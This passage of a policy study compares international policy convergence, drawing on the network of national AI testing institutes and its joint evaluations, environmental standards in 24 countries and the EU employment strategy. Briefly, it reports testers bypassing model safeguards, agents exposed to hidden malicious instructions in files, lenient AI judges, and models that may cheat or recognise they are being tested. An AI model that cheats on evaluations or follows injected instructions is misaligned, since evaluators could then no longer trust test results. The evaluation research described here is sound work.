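Germany can choose among several foreign designs for its new institute and has seen some of them go wrong. Wählisch reports that the institute, DE-AISI, will analyse the capabilities and risks of advanced models and work with international partners towards common standards. The subject had gained attention in Germany during a public debate about whether attackers could use the AI model Claude Mythos against the country's financial system. Again, a shared external problem partly explains what might otherwise look like imitation, although the institute uses the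 name Britain adopted for its own in 2025.

By September 2026 the government had not decided what the institute would be able to do. Bitkom, the digital industry association, wanted a narrow research body that would study threats from the most advanced models to national security and technological sovereignty and stay out of regulation. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence wanted the remit to cover privacy, ethics, human oversight and the use of AI in fields such as employment, healthcare and policing. Either proposal would produce an AI institute, so a count of adopters would not show the difference between them.

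Munich, Berlin, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken were competing to host the institute. Munich advertised its technology companies, Berlin its federal ministries, and the other two their research strengths. The location may affect whom the institute can hire and which officials it sees every week, but Wählisch rightly treats the mandate as the more important choice.

The most important open question is what should happen when the German institute finds a serious danger. Wählisch asks which authority could then demand corrective action, and when the federal cybersecurity office, the Federal Network Agency or the EU's AI Office would have to become involved. Germany can copy little from Britain or the United States here. The UK government says that its institute's findings inform its regular dealings with AI companies, national security partners and other countries, but the institute cannot order a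 fix or delay a release. The American centre's one practical source of influence is an agreement to support evaluation when federal agencies buy AI, which might matter to developers that want government customers. A formal route from the German institute to a regulator would depart from both original models and make the institute more effective.

### Division of labour or nominal adoption?

Governments have converged most clearly in their decisions to create institutes, though this depends on which countries one counts. Nearly all members of the international network now have an institute, but these governments had already shown interest. Among all the world's countries, the share with an institute has risen from none to a small minority, so countries have become slightly less alike when measured by the share of pairs that match. In talk, a common label spread in 2024 and then began to fall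 out of shared use as the two leaders abandoned it, although officials still use the same terms for evaluations and frontier models.

The institutes' activities have converged much less. The British and American bodies arrange to test models before release, Canada's funds much outside research, and France's coordinates agencies that already had their own duties. There are almost no results to compare. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. This comes closest to passing the function test that Radaelli applied to impact assessment. But finding a flaw does not show that the developer fixed it or would have missed it on its own.

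Much of the variation in practice is defensible. A handful of companies build the most advanced models, and they would gain little from ten governments running the same test on each one. A small institute can do more good by studying how models behave in its own language, or by training researchers, than by running a weaker copy of Britain's tests. Adoption was also more than nominal in most of these countries. Canada and Singapore funded the work, and South Korea wrote its institute into law. They adapted a foreign idea to domestic purposes, as Denmark did with impact assessment.

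But a division of labour also requires those who do a task to share what they learn with those who don't. Britain shares its tools, and the AI Security Institute says it wants to lower the barrier for others doing the same work. Its detailed findings on unreleased models are harder to share, because the models belong to someone else. Fortune (2026) reported that the United States has not published even its voluntary framework for vetting models before release. In 2026 Britain, which has the best-staffed institute of its kind, spent 17 days waiting for another government to finish testing first. Leaving testing to Britain or the United States makes sense for an institute only if it can see the results when it needs them, and so far it has no right to see them.

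## Environmental standards in 24 countries, 1970 to 2000

The first AI institutes are only three years old, too young to show whether regular contact between governments makes their policies more alike. Environmental policy has a much longer record. *Environmental Policy Convergence* (Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer, 2008) followed 40 environmental measures in 24 industrialised countries from 1970 to 2000, and concluded that communication within international bodies had done about as much as binding international law to bring national policies together. If so, this strongly supports Knill and Lenschow's prediction about voluntary exchange.

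The sample included 14 of the 15 EU members in 2000 (all but Luxembourg), five Central and Eastern European countries, Norway, Switzerland, the United States, Japan and Mexico. The measures ranged from car exhaust limits to forest protection and recycling targets.

### How similar the policies became

Experts in each country reported what policies it had in 1970, 1980, 1990 and 2000. The researchers recorded whether a country had a policy for each of 40 measures. They also recorded the type of instrument, such as a tax or an emission standard, for 28 of the measures and the exact limit or rate for 21, for a total of 89 items.

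They then compared all 276 pairs of countries. A pair scored one point for each policy or instrument that both countries had. For exact limits, the score depended on the gap between the two countries' limits relative to the spread of limits across the sample. If that spread was 10 milligrams per litre and two countries' limits differed by 2, they scored 0.8. A pair that scored all 89 points would be 100 per cent similar.

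| Average similarity of country pairs | 1970 | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 89 items | 4% | 14% | 29% | 56% |
| Whether a policy exists | 3% | 12% | 30% | 65% |
| Type of instrument | 6% | 21% | 38% | 61% |
| Exact limit or rate | 0% | 7% | 17% | 33% |
| Items with a binding international standard | 4% | 26% | 45% | 67% |
| Items without one | 5% | 9% | 19% | 45% |

Similarity rose from 5 to 45 per cent even among policies with no binding standard. These figures probably understate the change, because many of the most widely adopted policies became binding during the period and so left this group.

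But the size of the increase depends on how pairs of countries with no policy are counted. Holzinger and colleagues scored these pairs as dissimilar because there was nothing to compare. The earlier example of ten countries and a testing requirement counted such a pair as a match. Under that rule, based on the study's adoption figures, 84 per cent of pairs would have matched in 1970, 67 per cent in 1990 and 73 per cent in 2000. Much of the rise in the table therefore reflects the spread of environmental policy to countries that had almost none. Denmark, for example, had one of the 40 measures in 1970 and 39 in 2000. Countries became more alike under both rules only in the 1990s.

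The evidence on exact limits also depends on the measure. The researchers calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average, and found that it fell only slightly, from 0.73 in 1980 to 0.68 in 2000. They distrust this result because a few outlying countries can distort it. Dividing by a shrinking average also distorts it. For carbon monoxide from cars, the coefficient more than tripled in the 1980s, even though the standard deviation fell from about 9 grams per kilometre to 7.5. The limits moved slightly closer together, but their average fell much faster.

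It is clearer that countries were converging towards stricter standards. In *Is There Convergence of National Environmental Policies?*, Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer (2009) recorded every change to 17 limits and targets between 1970 and 2005. Of 918 changes, 865 introduced or tightened a standard and 53 loosened one. In *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a companion book, Knill, Holzinger and Arts add that the average gap between national policies and the strictest available option shrank considerably.

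### Law, communication or competition?

Holzinger and colleagues tested three explanations for the convergence. The first was binding harmonisation, which they measured by whether both countries in a pair belonged to the EU and by how many other treaties and organisations both had joined, giving more weight to those with stronger powers of enforcement. The second was communication, which they measured by shared membership of 35 international bodies. They gave more weight to bodies whose members interacted often and on many subjects, and to countries that had belonged for longer. The third was regulatory competition, in which governments adjust their rules so that domestic industry doesn't lose business to foreign rivals. They measured it by trade between the two countries and the openness of their economies.

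They then estimated how much each factor added to a pair's convergence over a decade, controlling for the other factors and for domestic conditions such as income, culture and energy use. The table converts the main estimates into percentage points. The EU row compares pairs in which both countries were members with all other pairs. Each of the other rows shows the effect of scoring one standard deviation higher on that factor. Estimates in brackets are not statistically distinguishable from zero at the 10 per cent level.

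| Extra convergence per decade, in percentage points | All items | Binding standard exists | No binding standard | Whether a policy exists | Exact limit or rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the EU | 3.0 | 7.7 | (−1.9) | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Joined the same other treaties and bodies | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Communication through shared membership | 3.6 | 4.1 | (1.8) | 6.4 | −2.1 |
| Trade between the two | (1.1) | 3.0 | (−0.7) | (−0.6) | (1.2) |

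Across all items, the effect of communication (3.6 points) is close to that of joining the same treaties and bodies (4.0). The claim that communication matters as much as law is based on this comparison, but the estimate is not very stable. In a simpler model that leaves out trade and domestic conditions, communication adds only 1.7 points and shared treaties add 5.0. The 276 country pairs are also not independent, since each country appears in 23 of them, so the results may look more certain than they are. Holzinger and colleagues acknowledge this problem but expect the bias to be limited.

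The column for policies with no binding standard is the most relevant to voluntary standards. Communication adds 1.8 points there, and the true effect could easily be zero. Countries did become more alike on these policies, but the study does not establish that communication was the reason. The effect is somewhat clearer where a binding standard existed. Holzinger and colleagues suggest that EU laws attracted wide attention and that countries outside the EU copied them. Those countries would have been acting voluntarily, but the rules they copied were compulsory within the EU.

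Communication also helped to spread policies, adding 6.4 points to convergence on whether a policy existed, but it slightly reduced convergence on exact limits. Jordan and Liefferink (2005) compared environmental policy in ten countries and likewise found a very mixed pattern, with some elements converging faster than others. Impact assessment spread in much the same way, with nearly every government adopting the procedure but far fewer doing the full analysis. In AI policy, the equivalent would be many governments requiring a safety test but each setting a different pass mark.

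Shared membership is an indirect measure of communication, because two governments can belong to the same bodies without their officials discussing a particular policy or learning anything from each other. The United States is a founding member of the OECD, yet it had only 17 of the 40 measures in 2000, the fewest of any country in the sample.

The measure of binding law has a similar weakness. Holzinger and colleagues expected harmonisation to affect only policies with a binding standard, but joining the same treaties and bodies predicted almost as much convergence for policies without one. The measure may also capture contact between officials, in which case the study may underestimate the effect of communication. Alternatively, governments already inclined to regulate may have tended to join the same bodies.

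Holzinger and colleagues address this second possibility by arguing that no country joins the EU, the United Nations or the OECD because of its environmental preferences. For treaties on a single environmental problem, where the objection has more force, they reply that governments can want the same policy without having adopted it. A government may want to reduce pollution that crosses borders but hesitate to impose the cost on its own industry while its neighbours do nothing. A treaty that also binds its neighbours lets it act. As a further precaution, they generally measured the possible causes at the start of each decade and convergence during the decade.

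This is a good answer for binding treaties, but a weaker defence of the finding on communication. A discussion forum doesn't bind anyone, so it can't assure a government that its neighbours will act too. A government already keen on reform might attend the meetings and pass the laws it would have passed anyway.

The results give little support to the theory of regulatory competition. Neither trade nor economic openness had a detectable effect on convergence overall, and standards generally became stricter even for industrial processes, where strict rules raise costs and the theory predicts a race to the bottom. Trade significantly increased convergence only for the group of policies with a binding standard, probably because EU members both trade heavily with one another and share laws. Competitive pressure may still have existed, since governments could have agreed on common rules to stop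 one another from cutting standards, but Knill, Holzinger and Arts say their data can hardly test this. Holzinger and colleagues also warn against generalising from a field that "started from scratch in the 1970s". This warning matters less for government testing of AI, which is also new.

### Heavy metals and Hungary's German limits

Holzinger and colleagues illustrate convergence through communication with the limits on lead, copper, chromium and zinc in the waste water that factories discharge into rivers and lakes. The number of countries with limits rose from 6 in 1970 to 17 in 1990 and 23 in 2000, although no international body had set binding ones. The limits also became stricter, even though strict limits are expensive for industry and regulatory competition should therefore have kept them weak. The average limit for lead fell from about 5 milligrams per litre in 1970 to 0.52 in 1990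 and 0.36 in 2000, and the average for chromium fell from about 25 to 1.67 and then 0.95. The 1970 averages come from very few countries, but the averages kept falling after 1990, when most of the sample had limits.

Holzinger and colleagues attribute this largely to governments learning from one another. They say that discussions of a common water policy, especially within the EU, led countries with weak rules to adopt the leaders' strict limits, and they cite Hungary's copying of German standards as an example. Their source is a case study by Knill, Tosun and Heichel (2008), in *Balancing competitiveness and conditionality*, based on 18 interviews in Hungary and Mexico. However, Knill, Tosun and Heichel give a different main reason for the change.

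A 1984 decree had already given Hungary limits that were formally much stricter than those of environmentally progressive Western countries, but they were not mandatory, and state enterprises found it cheaper to pay the fines. Little changed until Hungary became an official applicant for EU membership in 1998. In 2000 the European Commission reported that Hungary was falling behind on EU environmental requirements, and in 2001 Hungary introduced a new system modelled on Germany's. The reform kept the general limits for the four metals at their 1984 levels, but made them compulsory and added separate limits for 40 industrial sectors.

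The example is weak evidence for communication. The reform came after the study's data end, so it cannot have contributed to the convergence in the data. Hungary was also trying to join the EU, which had no limits for these metals but had related directives requiring countries to reduce pollution by using the best available technology. These directives narrowed the choice of limits.

The prospect of EU membership explains why Hungary reformed when it did, but not why it chose the German system. It could have met the EU's requirements with the looser rules of Portugal or Greece, which were closer to its own level of development. An interviewee told the researchers that Hungary had based its system on Germany's, and Knill and colleagues point out that Germany was its main trading partner, so trade or familiarity may explain the choice. A network of AI institutes has no reward comparable to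 EU membership to offer a government that adopts stricter rules.

Hungary's new limits were also stricter in law than in practice. Several interviewees described enforcement as lax, and one said that the authorities did not enforce the standards. Officials expected large new foreign-owned plants to comply at once, but gave older domestic firms time to adjust. Knill and colleagues argue that regulatory competition had moved from the rules to their enforcement, because strict laws satisfied the EU while lenient inspections protected firms that could not afford cleaner technology. The researchers admit that they can't prove the government intended this, and an understaffed inspectorate would produce much the same pattern.

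Holzinger and colleagues could not have detected this in the larger study, because their data cover only the policies governments adopted, not enforcement or effects on pollution. The European Environment Agency's *Industrial pollutant releases to water* reports that industrial releases of heavy metals to European waters fell between 2010 and 2016 and then levelled off, but a total for the whole EU cannot show what any country's limits achieved.

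Formal limits can be misleading, as they were in Mexico. In 1988, while seeking closer trade with the United States, the Mexican government copied American limits for the same four metals. It had no penalty for breaking them until 1991, and Knill and colleagues judge that the limits had no practical relevance until the second half of the 1990s. A 1996 reform extended limits to every industry and brought a more serious effort to enforce them, but it raised the permitted concentration of zinc from 1 milligram per litre to 20. Holzinger and colleagues (2009) attribute much of the loosening of zinc limits to Mexico and Eastern European countries, which were setting "realistic" standards for the first time. In the data, Mexico's reform counts as a loosening on zinc, although it may have been the first time the limits affected what factories did.

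## The international network of AI institutes and its shared testing methods

Holzinger and colleagues had to infer communication from shared memberships, but AI institutes have left a fuller record. Since 2024, they have run joint tests through their international network, published many of the results, and produced guidance on evaluating models. Researchers can use this record to trace some methods from one country to another.

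### Ten members and no published voting rule

Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and its members first met in San Francisco that November. The members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, and the same ten were members in July 2026. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), Italy and Germany were also potential members because they had signed the Network's founding statement. But in September 2024 the American government announced that Kenya would be the last member for the time being.

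NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* (2024), the fact sheet for that first meeting, named the United States as the first chair and left governance and the frequency of meetings for members to discuss. It gave no voting rule or procedure for settling disagreements. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) describes the members as technical organisations. No member has to follow the network's results, and members seem to work by consensus, publishing the points on which they agree and listing others as open questions.

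The members also agreed in 2024 that assessments of AI risk should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. Governments are unlikely to object to any of these criteria, which leave open how to carry out an assessment. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) had suggested the more demanding task of seeking consensus on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they will handle dangerous capabilities. The Network's best-practice guidance has instead been about evaluation.

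In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and dropped "safety" from the Network's name, as Britain and the United States had done with their own institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the new name as reflecting a renewed focus on the science of measurement. Britain also became the Network's coordinator.

### One model, three scores

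The first joint exercise was a pilot in October and November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. The benchmarks were probably already too easy to separate the best models, but the teams wanted to compare their methods and were not trying to learn anything new about Llama. They met weekly and recorded their settings. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives these scores:

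| Test of Llama 3.1 405B | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems, first result | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| School maths problems, after joint debugging | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Reading comprehension (score out of 100) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

On the maths problems, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, but Singapore's score was 6.5 points below the American one. The teams shared their code, read through the model's answers together and found two causes. One was the limit on tokens, the short pieces of text a model produces, which cuts the model off before it reaches an answer if set too low. The other was parsing, the way a program picks out the final answer from the model's text. A program set to accept only "18" might mark "18 dollars" as wrong.

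The share of answers counted as correct in Singapore then rose by 6.3 percentage points, although the model had not changed. The standard deviation of the three countries' scores fell from 2.8 points to 0.7. If the three governments had shared a pass mark of 92 per cent, the model would at first have failed in Singapore and passed in the other two countries.

The British and American scores still differed by 1.6 points, more than their margins of error combined (0.6 and 0.5). One possible reason is that Singapore and the United States used the same eight worked examples and Britain did not.

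The reading test produced a larger gap for a different reason. It is scored with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision (P) is here the share of the model's words that belong in the answer, and recall (R) is the share of the correct answer's words that the model gives. The formula is F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R). If the correct answer has two words and the model gives both plus two others, P is 0.5, R is 1 and F1 is 0.67.

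The American team let the model reason before answering and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. The British team gave basic instructions with no examples, and the Singaporean team gave basic instructions with four examples. The American score was 9.4 points above the British one. The teams had chosen different prompts on purpose to see how much they mattered, so the gap was not an error. The higher score is a better guide to what a determined user could get out of the model, while the lower one may be closer to what a casual user would see.

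The American team also ran a third benchmark on its own, in fourteen languages. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the team had given all its examples of reasoning in English, and the members concluded that native speakers could help make such tests fairer.

### Languages and agents

The second exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and Britain and published in February 2025, followed up on this point. Members translated or checked questions in ten languages, from Cantonese to Telugu. They wanted to know whether the safeguards of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, worked equally well in each language when users asked about crime or private information, or tried to trick the model into breaking its rules. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Other AI models graded the answers, and people fluent in each language then reviewed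 them.

The automatic grades looked fairly similar across languages, but the human reviewers found errors in them, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. The reviewers also didn't always agree with one another, and asked for more detailed grading criteria. Separately, Britain ran two sets of cybersecurity tests on Mistral Large, one of which France contributed, while Japan and South Korea supplied translations.

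The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents, which are models that can use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which covered nine languages, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a larger closed model passed about 46 per cent of the fraud and leak tests on average and a smaller open one about 23 per cent.

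Agents often failed on harmless requests, either by refusing them or by being unable to use the tools, so a failure in these figures does not always mean that the agent did harm. On harmful requests, an agent passed only by refusing outright.

The Canadian team found that both models did better in Farsi than in English when the user's request was innocent but a file or web page the agent would read contained a hidden malicious instruction. After looking more closely, the team concluded that the models were less able to carry out the hidden instruction in Farsi, not more careful. It expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves. An institute without Farsi speakers would probably have missed this explanation.

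The two AI judges disagreed with human reviewers in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases on average, and were usually more lenient. When a user asked an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, the judges classed the request as harmless.

For the cybersecurity tests, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-weight models, called E and F, on two public benchmarks. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) describes the AI Office's role as contributing technical expertise. Each team changed one setting at a time. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million per attempt produced almost no extra successes. The choice of benchmark affected the results far more than any setting did.

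The report contradicts itself on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. In the detailed analysis, model E did worse at high temperatures and model F was barely affected, but the list of key findings reverses the two models. The British institute (UK AISI) repeats the list's version in its summary, *International joint testing exercise*. The list is probably wrong, since several separate parts of the analysis agree with each other. On one benchmark, model E's average score fell by 39 per cent between the lowest and highest temperatures.

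The teams also found a task whose instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", an error that caused four of ten attempts to fail. Three institutes could run the same flawed task, get the same low score and all underestimate the model, so agreement between institutes does not prove that their results are accurate.

The members learned from one exercise to the next. After the pilot, they agreed in advance on prompts for the second round's cybersecurity tests, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this saved time. In the third round, they used two AI judges instead of one and kept the judges' verdicts off the reviewers' main sheet to avoid influencing the reviewers.

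American involvement is harder to follow. The original account of the second exercise credits the United States with input and analysis on cybersecurity, but the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) does not list it as a participant. The United States is not among the participants in the third exercise, although the teams used an American version of one of the benchmarks. The US government was reorganising its institute around that time, which may explain the absence.

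### British and American tests before release

The Network's exercises used models that were already available. In late 2024, the British and American institutes also tested two commercial models before their developers released them, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes their tests as "separate but complementary". The institutes discussed their methods and findings, but each ran its own tasks.

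The table shows their main results on cybersecurity. The last column gives the best score among the other models each institute tested for comparison.

| Model and tests | Tasks solved | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US (40 public tasks) | 32.5% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, UK (apprentice-level tasks) | 36% | 29% |
| o1, US (40 public tasks) | 45% | 35% |
| o1, UK (apprentice-level tasks) | 46% | 46% |
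| o1, UK (easier, non-expert tasks) | 79% | 90% |

Sonnet came slightly behind the best comparison model in the American tests and ahead of it in the British tests. The pattern was reversed for o1. Some of this is noise, since the difference between 32.5 and 35 per cent on 40 tasks is a single task. The institutes also used different tasks. All 40 American tasks were public, while 32 of the 47 British tasks were private, so developers could not have trained their models on those 32.

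Two sets of tests cover more than one, and this may be the better use of a short period of access. But the institutes did not run the same tasks, so the results cannot show whether they would have reached the same score. The pilot on Llama is better evidence on that question.

US AISI and UK AISI both mostly ran their agents in a similar loop of steps and at the same temperature. According to their technical report on o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), the American team had also rebuilt its public benchmark to work with agents based on Inspect, the British testing software. The American institute thus changed its practice by adopting the British institute's tool, well before the Network had any written guidance.

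The two institutes did not use either joint report to judge whether the developer should release the model. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) state this in a disclaimer at the start of the technical report on Sonnet, and call the results a partial assessment. Both teams could get around Sonnet's safeguards, but they noted that what counts as a harmful request is often subjective, and that Britain and the United States approach this question differently.

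Cooperation continued after the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). UK AISI says the two bodies worked with Anthropic and OpenAI to find and fix weaknesses in the companies' systems. But access depends on agreements with individual developers, and the Network is not a party to them. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI reached agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to the article, CAISI had also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and President Trump's AI plan.

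### From San Diego to Seoul

At the San Diego meeting in December 2025, members discussed evaluation methods with researchers and companies. The points they agreed on appeared in February 2026 in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. There were eight:

- Evaluators should decide what an evaluation is for before they run it.
- They should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work.
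- They should fit the settings to the purpose, such as finding a model's best performance or its everyday performance.
- They should check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts.
- They should report each evaluation separately.
- They should make the main findings clear to non-specialists.
- They should make results robust and include estimates of uncertainty.
- They should consider different languages and cultures.

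These are more specific than the six adjectives of 2024, and several match lessons from the joint exercises. Still, most are ordinary good practice in any field that involves measurement.

Members had not settled whether an evaluation should rest on a risk model, an account of how the ability under test could lead to real harm. They also left open what evaluators should do first when money and time are short, how much information they should share, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system rather than only the model inside it.

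Meanwhile NIST, CAISI's parent agency, was preparing its own draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026 and described its practices as voluntary. Outside researchers responded. One response, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), presented its researchers' findings on how reliable AI agents are.

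As coordinator, Britain led work to turn the February list into fuller guidance. The Network completed its first best-practice document in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The AI Security Institute reports that three members also published papers on the open questions. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems. Canada argued for openness about methods, except for details that could help someone misuse a model, such as test questions about biological weapons. France advised evaluators with limited resources to ask first which decision their results could change.

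### What evaluators should do

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for third-party evaluators, which are organisations that test models made by others. It covers evaluations that a computer can grade and assumes that the evaluator will use existing tests.

An evaluator should first write down the purpose of the evaluation, such as comparing several models or judging whether one could help with cyberattacks, and then define exactly which ability to measure and what to exclude. The evaluator should then check that the test measures the intended ability (construct validity) and that the result would also hold in real use (external validity). For instance, a model that saw the test questions during training may score well without having the ability.

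The guidance on comparability advises evaluators to always grade different models in the same way, but it allows them to vary the prompts in some cases. If they want to know what each model is capable of, they should give each one the instructions that suit it. Under this rule, the British and American reading scores of 73.3 and 82.7 could both be acceptable, provided each team stated its aim and recorded its prompts.

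Elicitation means finding the instructions and settings that bring out a model's abilities. An evaluator who keeps adjusting the prompt until the score improves may end up with a prompt that works only on those particular questions. To prevent this, evaluators split the questions into three separate sets. They explore with two to five questions, adjust their prompts on 70 to 80 per cent of the total, and use the remaining 20 to 30 per cent only for the final score.

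With a benchmark of 100 questions, an evaluator might use 4 to explore, 72 to adjust and 24 for the final score. If a model gets half of the 24 right, its score has a standard error of about 10 percentage points (the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 24), so the evaluator could not tell it apart from a noticeably better or worse model. The percentages suit large benchmarks more than small ones. According to the guidance, they are a rule of thumb, and the absolute number of questions usually matters more.

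Evaluators should also keep full records, including everything the model received and produced, the model's version, the company hosting it, the exact version of the test code, and all settings. The pilot teams used such records to find out why their maths scores differed. Evaluators should check a sample of automatic grades against human judgement, start with small trial runs, and read transcripts for signs that a model cheated or recognised that it was being tested.

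The guidance leaves out much of AI safety testing, including attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, and studies of a model's propensities (what it tends to do, as opposed to what it can do). It also omits uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people compared with, say, an internet search, and it does not explain how to design new tests or interpret the results. The Network may take up some of these subjects later, and the AI Security Institute says agents will get particular attention.

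As a result, the guidance omits most of the work on safeguards and agents from the second and third joint exercises. The July document also has no section on languages and cultures, even though these were one of the eight points in February and the subject on which members such as Kenya, Japan and Canada had contributed most visibly.

### Mutual learning or one leading model?

NIST said in February 2026 that the San Diego consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts, including the draft guidance, and that CAISI would keep advocating for American interests in the Network. The July document supports part of NIST's claim about CAISI's influence. It names NIST AI 800-2 as the most notable work it builds on, refers readers to it about ten times, and takes its three principles for test design (comparability, external validity and control of costs) from it.

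But the most detailed part, on elicitation, refers evaluators to a British protocol for splitting the questions. It also uses the British institute's term "elicitation" rather than the American draft's "performance optimisation". The recommended software is Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. Singapore also supplied a guide to testing applications, and the advice on reading transcripts comes partly from a joint British and American paper. On Bulmer and Padgett's scale this is synthesis, with the United States as the largest single source.

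The document's 27 references include publications by American, British and Singaporean government bodies and the European Commission, but none by the governments or institutes of the other six members. They also include no reports on the joint exercises. This is only indirect evidence, since a smaller member could have changed the text in a meeting without publishing anything. Even so, it looks more like learning among three or four well-equipped members than among all ten.

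It is also unclear whether the Network influenced NIST or NIST influenced the Network. The American draft dates from 2026, after the San Diego meeting, so NIST could have taken ideas from the members as well as given them some. Some of the agreement may not come from influence at all, because the members face the same technical problems and any competent team would eventually discover that token limits affect scores.

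Synthesis is a stronger outcome than Bulmer and Padgett would expect from purely voluntary exchange, where they predict influence at best. But synthesis here describes how members wrote a text, and Bulmer and Padgett's scale is meant for policies that governments adopt. Neither the document nor the AI Security Institute's account of its launch names any member that changed its practice because of the document, though both date from July 2026, too early to show an effect. The document is also poorly suited to changing the members' own practice, because it is addressed to outside evaluators and an institute could ignore all of it without breaking a commitment.

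An institute would give convincing evidence of adoption if it cited the guidance as its reason for starting to report a separate final test set or to publish how often its automatic grader disagreed with people. So far, the best evidence of change comes from joint work and shared tools. The second exercise ran more smoothly because of the first, and the American institute built its agents on British software.

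### Agreement on measurement and agreement on risk

Two governments can agree that a model solves 45 per cent of a set of hacking tasks and still disagree about what to do. One might think the model is too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards, and the other might decide that the benefit to people who defend computer systems outweighs the danger. Better measurement would settle whether the true figure is 45 or 35 per cent, but each government would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

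The Network has moved towards the first kind of agreement and away from the second. Its 2024 priorities included common approaches to interpreting test results, but its 2026 guidance excluded interpretation. Its members have not agreed on whether evaluators need a risk model, without which a score has no clear connection to harm. In environmental policy, contact between governments helped policies spread but did not bring exact limits closer together. The AI institutes have not yet tried to set limits through the Network.

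The Network has good reasons to begin with measurement. Governments that disagree about regulation can still cooperate on measurement, which is probably why the United States has stayed in the Network. A shared limit would also mean little if the same model could score 90 per cent in one country and 96 in another.

However, measurement and values are sometimes hard to separate. In the third exercise, reviewers had to decide whether an agent acted safely when it sent a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Some tasks of this kind had no agreed answer, so the pass rate depended partly on the reviewer's view of privacy. The Network's guidance largely avoids this problem because it deals mainly with capability tests, such as whether a model can solve a maths problem, and their results do not depend on how much risk a government will accept.

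## The European Employment Strategy: targets, peer review and no sanctions

Unlike the AI institutes, EU governments agreed on shared employment targets, but they gave nobody the power to punish a government that missed them. In 1997, after years of high unemployment, they added a chapter on employment to the EU treaties and launched the European Employment Strategy. At the 2000 Lisbon summit they named its procedure the open method of coordination, and later applied it to subjects such as pensions and social exclusion. *The Open Method of Coordination* (Radaelli, 2003) quotes the summit's aim of "achieving greater convergence towards the main EU goals".

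### How the method works

The cycle starts with guidelines, which the Commission prepares and national ministers adopt. The employment guidelines urged governments to rely less on passive measures, meaning benefits for people out of work, and more on active ones, such as training, help with job searches and wage subsidies. Some goals were numerical, such as raising the employment rate to 70 per cent overall and 60 per cent for women by 2010. Officials could compare countries' progress using common indicators.

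Each government then writes a national plan describing what it has done and intends to do, and the Commission and ministers assess it. In separate peer reviews, officials and experts from several countries meet to compare how they handle a particular problem. Ministers can then send a government recommendations on its weak points, and the cycle begins again. For example, ministers recommended in 2000, 2001 and 2002 that Sweden reduce taxes on labour, especially for low earners. Sweden could have ignored all three recommendations without facing a fine or a court case.

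The recommendations were supposed to pressure laggards by naming them, but governments weakened this part of the method. Copeland and ter Haar (2011), in *The (In)Effectiveness of the European Employment Strategy*, interviewed four EU officials about how the recommendations were written. Commission staff drafted them, and colleagues then standardised the wording and made sure that every country received a similar number. Governments could bargain over both the wording and the number. Because ministers approved all the recommendations together by consensus, each government had an informal veto. Of the ten countries in the study, France made the most policy changes and Germany the fewest, yet between 2007 and 2009 France received 11 recommendations and Germany 12.

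### A shared way of describing the problem

*The domestic implications of European soft law* (López-Santana, 2006) draws on more than sixty interviews from 2002 and 2003 with policymakers, experts, trade unionists and employers' representatives, at EU level and in Belgium, Spain and Sweden. Much of the European Employment Strategy copied Swedish policy, while Spain's labour market institutions differed greatly from what its guidelines recommended.

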